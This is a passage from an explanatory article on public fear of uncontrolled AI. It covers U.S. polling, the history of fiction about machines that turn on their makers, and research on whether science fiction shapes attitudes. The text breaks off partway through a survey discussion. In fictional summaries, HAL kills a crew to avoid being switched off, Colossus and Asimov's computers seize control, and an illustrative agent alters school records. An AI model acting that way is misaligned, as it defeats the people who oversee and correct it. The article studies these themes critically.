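# Public fear of uncontrolled AI: science fiction, hype and the idea of the AI box

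## What is the fear of unrestrained AI, and how common is it?

Fear of unrestrained AI is the worry that an artificial intelligence will act on its own goals and that people will no longer be able to stop or correct it. Fiction has long depicted this fear, and researchers study the related technical problem of how to control very capable systems. People usually attribute the fear to films, to distrust caused by commercial exaggeration, or to the public's lack of understanding of AI. One proposed remedy, AI boxing, would isolate a powerful system so that it could affect the world only through narrow, supervised channels.

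Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that lets computers do tasks that humans usually do, such as writing text, creating images or making decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flights exist, while an agent can also open the airline's site, compare the fares and buy the ticket. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It can fail without any malice. For example, an agent told to raise a pupil's test score might alter the school's records instead of helping the pupil learn. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

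A badly aligned AI system is unrestrained only if its operators can't switch it off or correct it. Otherwise, it is a faulty product. The usual argument is that superintelligence would make this loss of control much more likely, but an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be unrestrained.

Public reception is how people respond to a technology, including their feelings and beliefs about it, their trust in it, their use of it and their demands for rules. A single poll question measures at most one of these.

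### Rogue machines, bad people and lost jobs

The fear of unrestrained AI is the fear that machines will act on their own. Someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens them may mean this, or they may mean that people will misuse AI or that it will take jobs. Headlines often merge these fears, though they have different causes and call for different remedies. A fraudster who clones a voice has a system that does exactly what he wants, and better alignment with its user would only help him. Likewise, a company that replaces its clerks with software is in full control of that software.

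Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is the most direct attempt to separate the fear of unrestrained AI from the fear of misuse. The pollsters asked American adults which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Human misuse was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

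The question asked people to choose between the two fears, so it shows which worried them more, but not how worried they were about either. The 52% would include someone who is very afraid of rogue agents but slightly more afraid of a dictator with a good AI system, while someone only slightly uneasy about agents would be in the 33% if they had no worries about misuse.

The same poll's headline figure was much larger, with 73% of adults very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question covers every route to catastrophe, including a person using AI to build a weapon, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of the country expect a machine revolt. "Could potentially" is also a low bar, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sensibly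 be somewhat concerned, given what is at stake.

The timing may also have affected the results, since the poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. But 53% of Americans in that poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, so the warnings had not made people more pessimistic about AI in general.

Fewer people express this fear when the question is more demanding. In an October 2026 poll of Americans by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). More saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%) or eliminate many jobs (65%).

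About a third of American adults therefore seems a fair rough estimate for the strong form of the fear. It fits the 33% who see a high risk of extinction, the 38% who are very concerned about human survival and the 33% who worry more about autonomous agents than about misuse. These figures answer different questions, however, and may not describe the same people. The risk items also don't divide neatly between misuse and autonomous action. Respondents could take "AI hacking" to mean a criminal using a new tool or an agent breaking in unprompted.

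Fear of job loss is easier to measure, because pollsters ask about it by name. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Expecting job losses is not quite the same as fearing them, however. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. The share of workers who were concerned had risen from 21% in April 2025, but most still expected the losses to fall on other people.

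Many worries about AI fall outside all three fears. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers 13 areas of life across two survey waves that year. Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact over ten years and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online came next (61% negative), followed by employment (58%). Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is also a fear of losing control, but because people stop exercising it rather than because a machine rebels.

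### The level of concern since 2021

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the latest answers, from 3,488 adults surveyed in the last full week of June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Of these adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The ratio of concerned to excited has risen from about two to one in November 2021 (37% to 18%) to nearly six to one.

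Almost all of the rise in concern about AI among U.S. adults came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months just after the public debut of the chatbot ChatGPT. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts concern at 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30, however, concern is still rising.

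A change of wording can't account for the jump in concern. In 2021 Pew Research Center opened the question with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", which sounds less threatening than plain "AI". By December 2022 Pew had switched to the present wording, yet concern was only one point higher than the year before, and the jump came after that, while the wording stayed the same.

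Decades of films about murderous computers can't by themselves explain a 14-point rise in concern in about eight months, though they may well have shaped how people saw the new chatbots. The rise is also hard to explain by ignorance, because Americans were hearing more about AI in 2023 than in 2022.

Pew's question is also about daily life, and most people don't seem to picture a robot uprising when they answer it. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the first technology that came to mind when 5,119 adults thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still fear an AI like Skynet, but the 52% measures unease about AI in general, and it would be wrong to quote it as the share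 of people who fear losing control of machines.

### What happens when pollsters offer a middle answer

Pew lets people say they are "equally concerned and excited" about AI, and more than a third of them do. Other pollsters make respondents pick a side. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the statistics site Our World in Data to see how much such design choices matter. He included only surveys with probability samples, in which pollsters select people at random from the population, and left out the many opt-in polls that anyone can sign up for online. As his reason, he cited an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

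The table gives each organisation's general question about AI, with its 2026 results.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup with Bentley University, May | Harm against good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
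| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Harm against good in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in every row, but the lead ranges from 43 points in Pew's survey to 15 in the Ipsos survey. A writer could make Americans look terrified or fairly relaxed by accurately citing only one of the surveys.

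Offering a middle answer seems to draw more people from the positive side than from the negative. Between 9% and 18% of respondents gave a positive answer in polls that offered a middle option, compared with 34% and 42% in polls that didn't. The negative share differed much less, at 39% to 52% with a middle option and 55% to 57% without one. Much of the optimism in the two-way polls is therefore probably weak, coming from people who would have said "a bit of both" if they could. This evidence is limited because the five questions also differ in subject, covering feelings, the balance of harm and good, and the effect on the nation. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, offering the option to only one half.

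Strong views of AI were also more often negative. Roser notes that 17% of respondents in the Ipsos survey called AI extremely bad for society, while 2% called it extremely good.

Asking about concern and excitement separately also avoids the problem. When the Quinnipiac University Poll did so in March, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must be both. A question that makes people choose one feeling would miss this overlap.

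The surveys agree more on the balance of opinion than on the trend, and together they do not show that Americans grow more afraid of AI every year. Gallup found that 40% saw more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. But the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, while the share who expected more good fell only from 38% to 34%, so much of the increase may reflect undecided people making up their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that pessimism fell from 42% to 39% between early spring and summer 2026, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

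### More use without more trust

Fear does not seem to have kept people away from AI, since use grew in the year when Quinnipiac's harm figure rose most. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April of that year that 37% of adults had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about. Eleven months later, 51% had. The share who had used them for data analysis rose from 17% to 27%, and for making images from 16% to 24%.

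Trust in what the tools produce hardly changed. In April 2025, 22% of respondents thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 21% in March 2026. That difference is well within the margin of error of 3.3 points, although The Decoder headlined its report on the later poll *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

The drop in people who have never used AI, from 33% to 27%, may partly reflect a change in how the poll was conducted. In 2025 the pollsters read out "never" as a possible answer, but in 2026 respondents had to volunteer it, which fewer people tend to do. By contrast, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between early spring and summer 2026.

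Pew's surveys show a similar gap between people's use of AI and their expectations for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots as of February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though the 2024 question was somewhat different. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

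People were less gloomy about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI to have a negative impact and 23% a positive one. The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found the same gap: 57% called AI bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. The jobs figures follow the same pattern. The polls can't establish why the answers differ. People may judge their own lives by experience and society by what they hear, in which case films, advertising and news could have a large influence on their view of society. Or they may be right to distinguish the two, since a tool can help its user while filling the internet with rubbish.

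Trust in the people who make AI is even lower, or at least more lopsided. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had not much trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In 2025, 37% said that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests. The Decoder reports that this share rose to 47% by March 2026, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. Trust in government is not much higher. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

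This distrust makes it harder to separate fear of rogue machines from fear of bad people. Keeping an AI system under control requires people who are willing to pay for safeguards and to stop if the safeguards fail. A person can think the engineering problem is solvable and still fear unrestrained AI because they doubt that companies will make the effort. Such a person might choose either answer to Quinnipiac's question about misuse and autonomous agents. Distrust may also help explain why 86% in the September poll backed independent safety standards for AI companies, and why 64% in an October AP-NORC poll, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), thought the technology was moving too quickly.

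### Outside the United States

All these figures are American, and Americans are not typical. In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) compare the American results with Pew's international survey. In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries. Hollywood films about robots are shown around the world, and few people in any country understand how a chatbot works, so an explanation of the fear based on films or ignorance also has to account for why it varies so much between countries.

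## Where did the story of the machine that turns on its makers come from?

The oldest stories about artificial servants are not frightening. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, from around 800 BCE. In that poem, the smith god Hephaestus has golden maidens who can think and speak. They help him walk and never disobey him. Stories about a servant that escapes its maker's control came later, and writers developed the plot gradually.

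### Clay, flesh and steam

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. The German folklorist Jacob Grimm published a version in 1808 in which the golem has the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. It does the housework, but it grows every day. Its master can stop it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves the word for "dead". One careless master lets it grow until he can no longer reach its forehead. He tells the golem to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him. The golem has no grudge against him, and he dies because he waited too long to stop it.

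In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature has a motive for turning on its maker. Victor Frankenstein, a student, brings a body to life and then runs away in disgust. The creature teaches itself to speak and read, but everyone it approaches drives it off. When it asks Victor for a companion, he begins to make one, then destroys it because he fears that the pair would have children and threaten the human race. The creature takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. Much of the blame is Victor's, since he made a thinking being and took no responsibility for it.

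Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand, moved the threat from creatures such as the golem and Frankenstein's monster to machines in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution four years earlier, and Butler applied it to engines and clocks. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals, that people were breeding these machines, and that humans would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. In his account, people come to depend on machines so heavily that they cannot give them up, even if the machines never rebel or think. His half-joking remedy was to destroy every machine at once.

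The Czech playwright Karel Čapek turned this slow takeover into a slave revolt. His play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The robots are workers that a factory grows from artificial flesh. They are so cheap that humans stop working, and then stop having children. After a scientist at the factory makes some of the robots more like people, the robots come to resent their masters. Their revolt succeeds because the humans have forgotten how to do anything for themselves. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands.

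### Asimov's reply to the "Frankenstein complex"

By the end of the 1930s, American magazines had printed so many stories about robot revolts that the young writer Isaac Asimov was tired of them. He later called the fear that any artificial being will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex". In his stories, the public holds this prejudice so strongly that governments ban most robots from Earth. Asimov thought the fear was unreasonable because people build safeguards into other dangerous things, such as handles on knives and banisters on staircases, and he expected engineers to do the same with robots.

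His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in the story "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are meant to address the Frankenstein complex, the fear that robots will turn on their makers, by being built into the robot's brain. Frankenstein's creature would have been harmless if Victor had been kind to it, but an Asimov robot should be harmless however badly people treat it.

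Asimov got his plots from the ways the laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous for it. Its makers have strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive, but the order was casual. At a certain distance from the pool, the urges to obey and to survive are equally strong, so the robot runs in circles. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting his own life in danger, which triggers the First Law.

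Asimov's later story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) comes closer to unrestrained AI. Computers that manage the world economy conclude that they must protect their own position to protect humanity, so they quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them. They take control out of kindness, but nobody can correct them any longer. Asimov's laws led him to this outcome, although he had set out to write about machines that stay under control.

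Kanta Dihal, who studies how fiction portrays AI, calls the Three Laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. They were never an engineering proposal, and she finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

### From newspapers to the cinema

The story appeared in the news before the best-known films were made. In the 1940s, British newspapers warned that thinking machines would make many workers redundant and that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products", according to Oxford University Press (2018). When engineers showed the public a pilot model of the ACE, a computer designed by the mathematician Alan Turing, the press found it almost as frightening as the atom bomb. *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* may well have contributed to that alarm, but HAL and the Terminator came later.

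Film-makers took up AI as soon as the field had a name. In 1956, the year of the workshop that launched AI research, Robby the Robot appeared as a helpful servant in *Forbidden Planet*. He returned a year later to defeat an evil supercomputer, according to a Conversation article (2024) on research covering more than 50 films. Friendly and hostile AI therefore appeared in films almost together, but the hostile AI had more influence on the plot.

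In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the threat is a computer with a calm voice instead of a monster. HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and reports a fault that the crew can't find. Two astronauts agree to disconnect him if he proves unreliable, but HAL reads their lips and begins killing the crew. The film leaves his motives open. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL's orders conflicted, because he was supposed to give the crew accurate information while hiding the purpose of their mission. That conflict leads to the killings, which he carries out to avoid being switched off.

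In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a supercomputer and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it, which also locks out its makers. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when people disobey, and announces that it will keep the peace by ruling the world. The story is a clear early example of bad alignment because Colossus takes control in pursuit of the goal its makers gave it, preventing war.

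*The Terminator* (1984) also has a military computer, but one without good intentions. Skynet, a defence network, decides that all humans are a threat, starts a nuclear war and builds robots to hunt the survivors. One of these robots, which looks human, travels back in time to kill the mother of the resistance's future leader. The film represented the threat from a worldwide computer network as an armed robot with a human face, which is perhaps why newspapers still use its pictures. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the group's work "had a Terminator in it".

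The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) have already defeated humanity. They use human bodies as a source of energy and keep people's minds occupied with a simulation of ordinary life. Most people never try to stop the machines because they don't know the machines are in charge.

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the enemy is the Entity, a program that spreads through the world's networks, falsifies what people see there and seizes the nuclear weapons of one country after another. The heroes defeat it by trapping it in a storage device. The film repeats the nuclear plot of *Colossus*, but the Entity is not housed inside a mountain as Colossus was, and it can make any digital record untrustworthy. The fear of untrustworthy records suits an audience familiar with faked images and voices.

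### Four hopes, each with a fear

Revolt is only one of the fears in these stories. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, published *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which drew on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. According to *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024), these included the 35 highest-earning robot films, older fiction that was still in print or had become classic, and books of prediction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Cave and Dihal sorted the themes into four hopes and paired each with a fear. The films in the table illustrate the pairs.

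| Hope | Paired fear | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more like machines | *Transcendence* (2014): a dying scientist's mind is copied into a computer, and his wife comes to doubt that it is still him |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: people become unnecessary | *WALL·E* (2008): machines do everything for the passengers of a starship, who can barely walk |
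| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power on its owners | *The Terminator* (1984): a defence network attacks the people it should defend |

In each pair, the hope becomes the fear when people lose control of what they wished for. Dihal explains in a lecture that the two are hard to separate because people's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, and those qualities would let a machine choose not to fulfil the hopes. For example, a robot would need judgement to replace a soldier, and with that judgement it could refuse an order.

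The scheme is better for describing stories than for sorting them. Baker places *The Terminator* under ease and obsolescence as well as uprising, and finds all four fears in both *The Matrix* and *Minority Report* (2002), a film about police who arrest people for future crimes. If one film can fit every category, the scheme can't establish which fear is the most common. Its viewpoint is also limited. Cave and Dihal claim to describe only English-language Western stories, and *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds by reading the same hopes and fears in terms of gender. Gender matters most for gratification, since in films such as *Her* the user is a man and the machine has a woman's voice.

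The public finds some of the hopes more worrying than exciting. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a British survey in which 1,078 people were given short descriptions of all eight themes. Only ease and immortality made more people excited than concerned. The idea of AI as a perfect friend, which was meant to represent gratification, concerned 30% and excited 11%. Uprising concerned 45%, compared with 51% each for obsolescence and alienation. Fewer people had heard of uprising in the media or in conversation (44%) than had heard of obsolescence (55%) or ease (53%).

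### How often is the machine the villain?

The largest count of AI characters in film found that they were villains about half the time, a share that had stayed constant for seventy years. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia and label each AI character as friend or foe. The title of a 2025 video from the German broadcaster DW, *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies*, is therefore too strong. But AI became a much more common subject over those seventy years and now appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films, so audiences have far more hostile machines to watch than they once did, as well as far more friendly ones.

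Half may still be too high, because a plot summary will mention a murderous computer but can easily leave out a harmless one with a minor part. A University of Edinburgh list of AI characters in films has many such parts, including a helpful, tired librarian in *Aeon Flux* (2005) and a comic autopilot in *The Adventures of Pluto Nash* (2002). The article also doesn't report checking the model's labels against the judgement of human viewers. The AI in *Terminator 2* (1991) is hard to label as simply friend or foe, because a good Terminator fights a bad one.

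Smaller studies also find a mixture. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, collected 113 films by searching the film database IMDb for robots and artificial intelligence. They then used software to group passages from the plot synopses by the words that occurred together. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text. "Support", in which AI helps humans fight, made up 22%, and the rest covered themes such as relationships and government.

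These are shares of text, not of films, and long film series weigh heavily in them. *Terminator* films dominate the antagonist group and *Star Wars* films dominate the support group. The typical words of the antagonist group include "door", "truck", "shoot" and "gun", which would appear in the synopsis of almost any action film. The sample even includes *The Imitation Game* (2014), a film about Alan Turing's life.

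Oliveira and Yadollahi examined 34 popular films and film series about social robots (robots that interact with people). They found that film-makers tend to show robots as either very sociable or violent, with the sociable ones slightly more common. Their focus on social robots probably favoured friendly machines, because it left out those without bodies, such as HAL and Colossus.

Most of these samples favour successful Western films. For *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), students in Warsaw chose 51 films and 22 series, mostly from lists of the most popular, best-rated and highest-earning science fiction. The selection was entirely Western and not meant to be representative. The theme the students recorded most often was the attempt to make machines human by giving them bodies or feelings. Samples like this are a reasonable way to learn what large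 audiences saw, but they omit novels, unsuccessful films and most of the world's cinema.

None of these counts compares AI with other characters. Aliens, businessmen and scientists are often villains in science fiction too, and without counts of how often, nobody can tell whether film-makers treat AI unusually badly.

### Why writers prefer trouble

A plot needs a problem, and an AI that works properly tends to solve problems. If HAL had run the ship well, the astronauts would have had an uneventful journey. Stories about friendly machines need problems too. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) divides AI films into stories of threat, in which the AI is evil, liberation, in which it is good, and relationships, in which it is harder to judge. In the relationship stories, romances and parent-child bonds with an AI eventually break down, and friendships begin with the human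 rejecting the machine.

The need for conflict doesn't explain why the machine starts it. In liberation stories humans are the oppressors, and *Blade Runner* (1982) gets plenty of drama from policemen who hunt artificial people. But a hostile AI has practical advantages for a writer. It can be as powerful as the plot requires, it needs no childhood or nationality, and the audience already knows the story. It can also be dull, and Stat Significant complains that the Entity lacks charisma even though it has a master plan.

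Writers also respond to the technology around them. Chris Weitz, the director of the horror film *AfrAId* (2024), told the NZ Herald that he originally wanted to write about companies that exploit people's data. A malicious AI became his focus after ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E began to astonish people. Public unease about real products shaped his film, although films are usually said to cause that unease.

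### Friendly robots and Japanese fiction

Japan is the usual counterexample to the idea that everyone tells this story. Its most famous robot is the hero of *Astro Boy*, a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952. A scientist builds the robot boy to replace his dead son, then rejects him because he doesn't grow. *Frankenstein* begins in much the same way, but Astro Boy finds a kinder guardian and spends his life protecting people. *Doraemon*, which began in 1969, is about a robot cat from the future who lives with a schoolboy and tries to help him out of trouble with gadgets, though these usually make things worse.

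The animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) goes further because its AI escapes. The Puppet Master, a program made for espionage, breaks free of its makers, declares itself a living being and asks for political asylum. The heroine, a policewoman with an artificial body, agrees to its request to merge with her. The Puppet Master is an unrestrained AI by any strict definition, but the film presents the merger more as a birth than as a disaster.

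But the machine revolt is familiar in Japan too. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, and Tezuka's own comic *Metropolis* (1949) has an artificial being that leads robots against humans. Western audiences, meanwhile, have loved R2-D2 and WALL·E. The two traditions therefore differ in emphasis, though it is uncertain by how much. The claim that Japanese fiction is friendlier to robots usually rests on a few beloved characters, while the film counts come mostly from Western cinema. A fair comparison would need samples of Japanese and American fiction chosen by the same rules.

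## Does watching science fiction make people more afraid of AI?

Many films feature hostile machines, but that doesn't show that films changed what people believe. Most researchers who study the question ask people what they watch and what they think of AI, then check whether the answers are correlated. Some researchers link science fiction to fear of AI, some link it to support for new technology, and others find no clear link. Two theories explain how films could have an effect, and they lead to different predictions.

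### Cultivation

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media moves people's beliefs towards what the media portray. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s from research on American television. When many programmes repeat the same picture of the world, viewers absorb it over years, mostly without noticing. When they later judge something they know little about, that picture comes to mind and they rely on it. For example, someone who watches crime dramas every night may overestimate the risk of being robbed, even though they know the stories are invented.

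The theory predicts that the heaviest viewers will hold the beliefs closest to what they see on screen, and that no single film will have much effect. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. If science fiction mostly shows AI as a threat, people who watch a lot of it should be more afraid of AI than people who watch little.

That condition is doubtful, because only about half of AI characters in films have been villains. People who watch both friendly and hostile machines might end up with mixed feelings. Similarly, studies have linked heavy television viewing both to more doubts about science and to more faith in its promise.

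### Narrative transportation

Absorption in a story, known as narrative transportation, is thought to weaken a person's resistance to the story's message. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this idea in 2000. An absorbed viewer concentrates on the plot, pictures the events and feels for the characters, which leaves little attention for finding fault. Someone gripped by HAL's attack on the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is unlikely to ask whether a computer could read lips. After the story ends, the viewer may still believe things it took for granted.

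On this account, a film's effect depends on how absorbed the viewer is, so one gripping film could change attitudes more than fifty dull ones. Knowing that a story is fiction may not weaken the effect much, since people seem to become about as absorbed in stories labelled as fiction as in stories labelled as fact. The direction of the effect depends on the story, so *The Terminator* should make an absorbed viewer more afraid of AI, while *WALL·E* should make them fonder of robots.

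The two processes can also work together. Absorbing stories may be the ones that shape beliefs over the years, and people who enjoy them will look for more.

In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about how much science fiction they watched and how absorbed they felt in it. The researchers also asked about two technologies that don't exist yet, mind uploading, which means copying a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which means changing another planet's environment so that humans can live there. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing both. Absorption seemed to explain this link for terraforming, because viewing made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for how absorbed people felt. It explained none of the link for mind uploading.

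This fits poorly with the idea that frightening stories simply frighten people. Mind uploading often goes horribly wrong on screen, as in an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants. Perhaps even a grim story can make a technology seem exciting. But the survey had no questions about AI, so it can't show whether the same is true there. Its measure of absorption is also imperfect. The researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who rarely watched science fiction, so the score partly measures how often people watch it.

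### Links to fear and links to support

The clearest evidence of a link between viewing and fear comes from a 2015 survey by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. They asked a random national sample of 1,541 Americans how often they watched science fiction and how afraid they were of autonomous robots and AI. About 26% reported a moderate or high level of fear. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. Pintér (2026) describes the link as moderate in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on the social effects of science fiction about AI and robots.

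Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a narrower subject, autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they explain that campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots" to attract attention to a complicated issue. Young and Carpenter wanted to know whether science fiction affected public opinion in this debate. Their 2018 paper uses a survey of 1,000 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in 2013.

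They tested four possible influences. According to Pintér, two made no significant difference overall: how the survey questions described the weapons, and whether people had been led to think about science fiction before answering. The other two concerned what people watched. Heavy consumers of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had been thinking about the genre beforehand. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were also more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

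Both theories would predict the difference between *Terminator* and *Star Trek* viewers, since it matches the content of the stories. But people choose which of the two to watch, and someone who dislikes the military may prefer one for reasons that have nothing to do with robots. Opposing a weapon is also different from fearing unrestrained AI. A person might want a ban because they expect a government to use the weapons as intended.

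The result on wording is more reliable, because the researchers controlled which words people saw. Carpenter reports that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question mentioned the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concludes that people fear the weapons themselves and that campaigners are using an existing concern. But this shows only that the phrase in the questionnaire had little effect. Films may still have contributed to the fear, since people had probably already seen killer robots on screen.

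Paul Brewer and colleagues published a representative American survey on this question in 2022. In Pintér's account of it, watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Viewers who followed technology news supported AI more, while those who regularly talked about technology with other people supported it less. Later research has nevertheless cited the survey as evidence that science fiction viewers are more supportive of AI.

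One possible explanation is that news and conversation affect what people take from films. An enthusiast who reads about medical AI may see a robot film as a preview of something useful, while friends who discuss the same film may dwell on what could go wrong. But testing several combinations of habits makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance, so this result needs to be replicated.

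Brewer and colleagues also looked at how people described AI in their own words. About 11% mentioned science fiction, such as *The Terminator*, HAL or *Star Trek*. About 13% described AI as a Pandora's box, meaning a technology that releases harms nobody can undo, and 9% called it a source of social progress.

Pintér writes that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal concluded from their 2019 British survey that popular science fiction images of AI produce more concern than hope. But the respondents were reacting to short descriptions in a questionnaire, and someone worried by the sentence "AI makes people unnecessary" may just dislike the prospect, whether or not they have seen a film about it. Familiarity also didn't consistently go with fear. Ease, one of only two themes that excited more people than they worried, was almost as well known as obsolescence.

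In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. About 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45% from social media and 42% from television reports and commentary. One American respondent used science fiction as evidence about the real world, wondering whether nobody else watched it and adding that "It ALWAYS ends badly". The 40% figure alone doesn't show whether people who learned from films were more worried than everyone else.

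### A survey of 1,222 Americans before ChatGPT

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues directly examined whether people believe what they see on screen. They surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, using quotas to match the population by age, education and gender. This was more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and few respondents could have held a long conversation with a machine, so if films ever made up for people's lack of experience with AI, they should have done so then.

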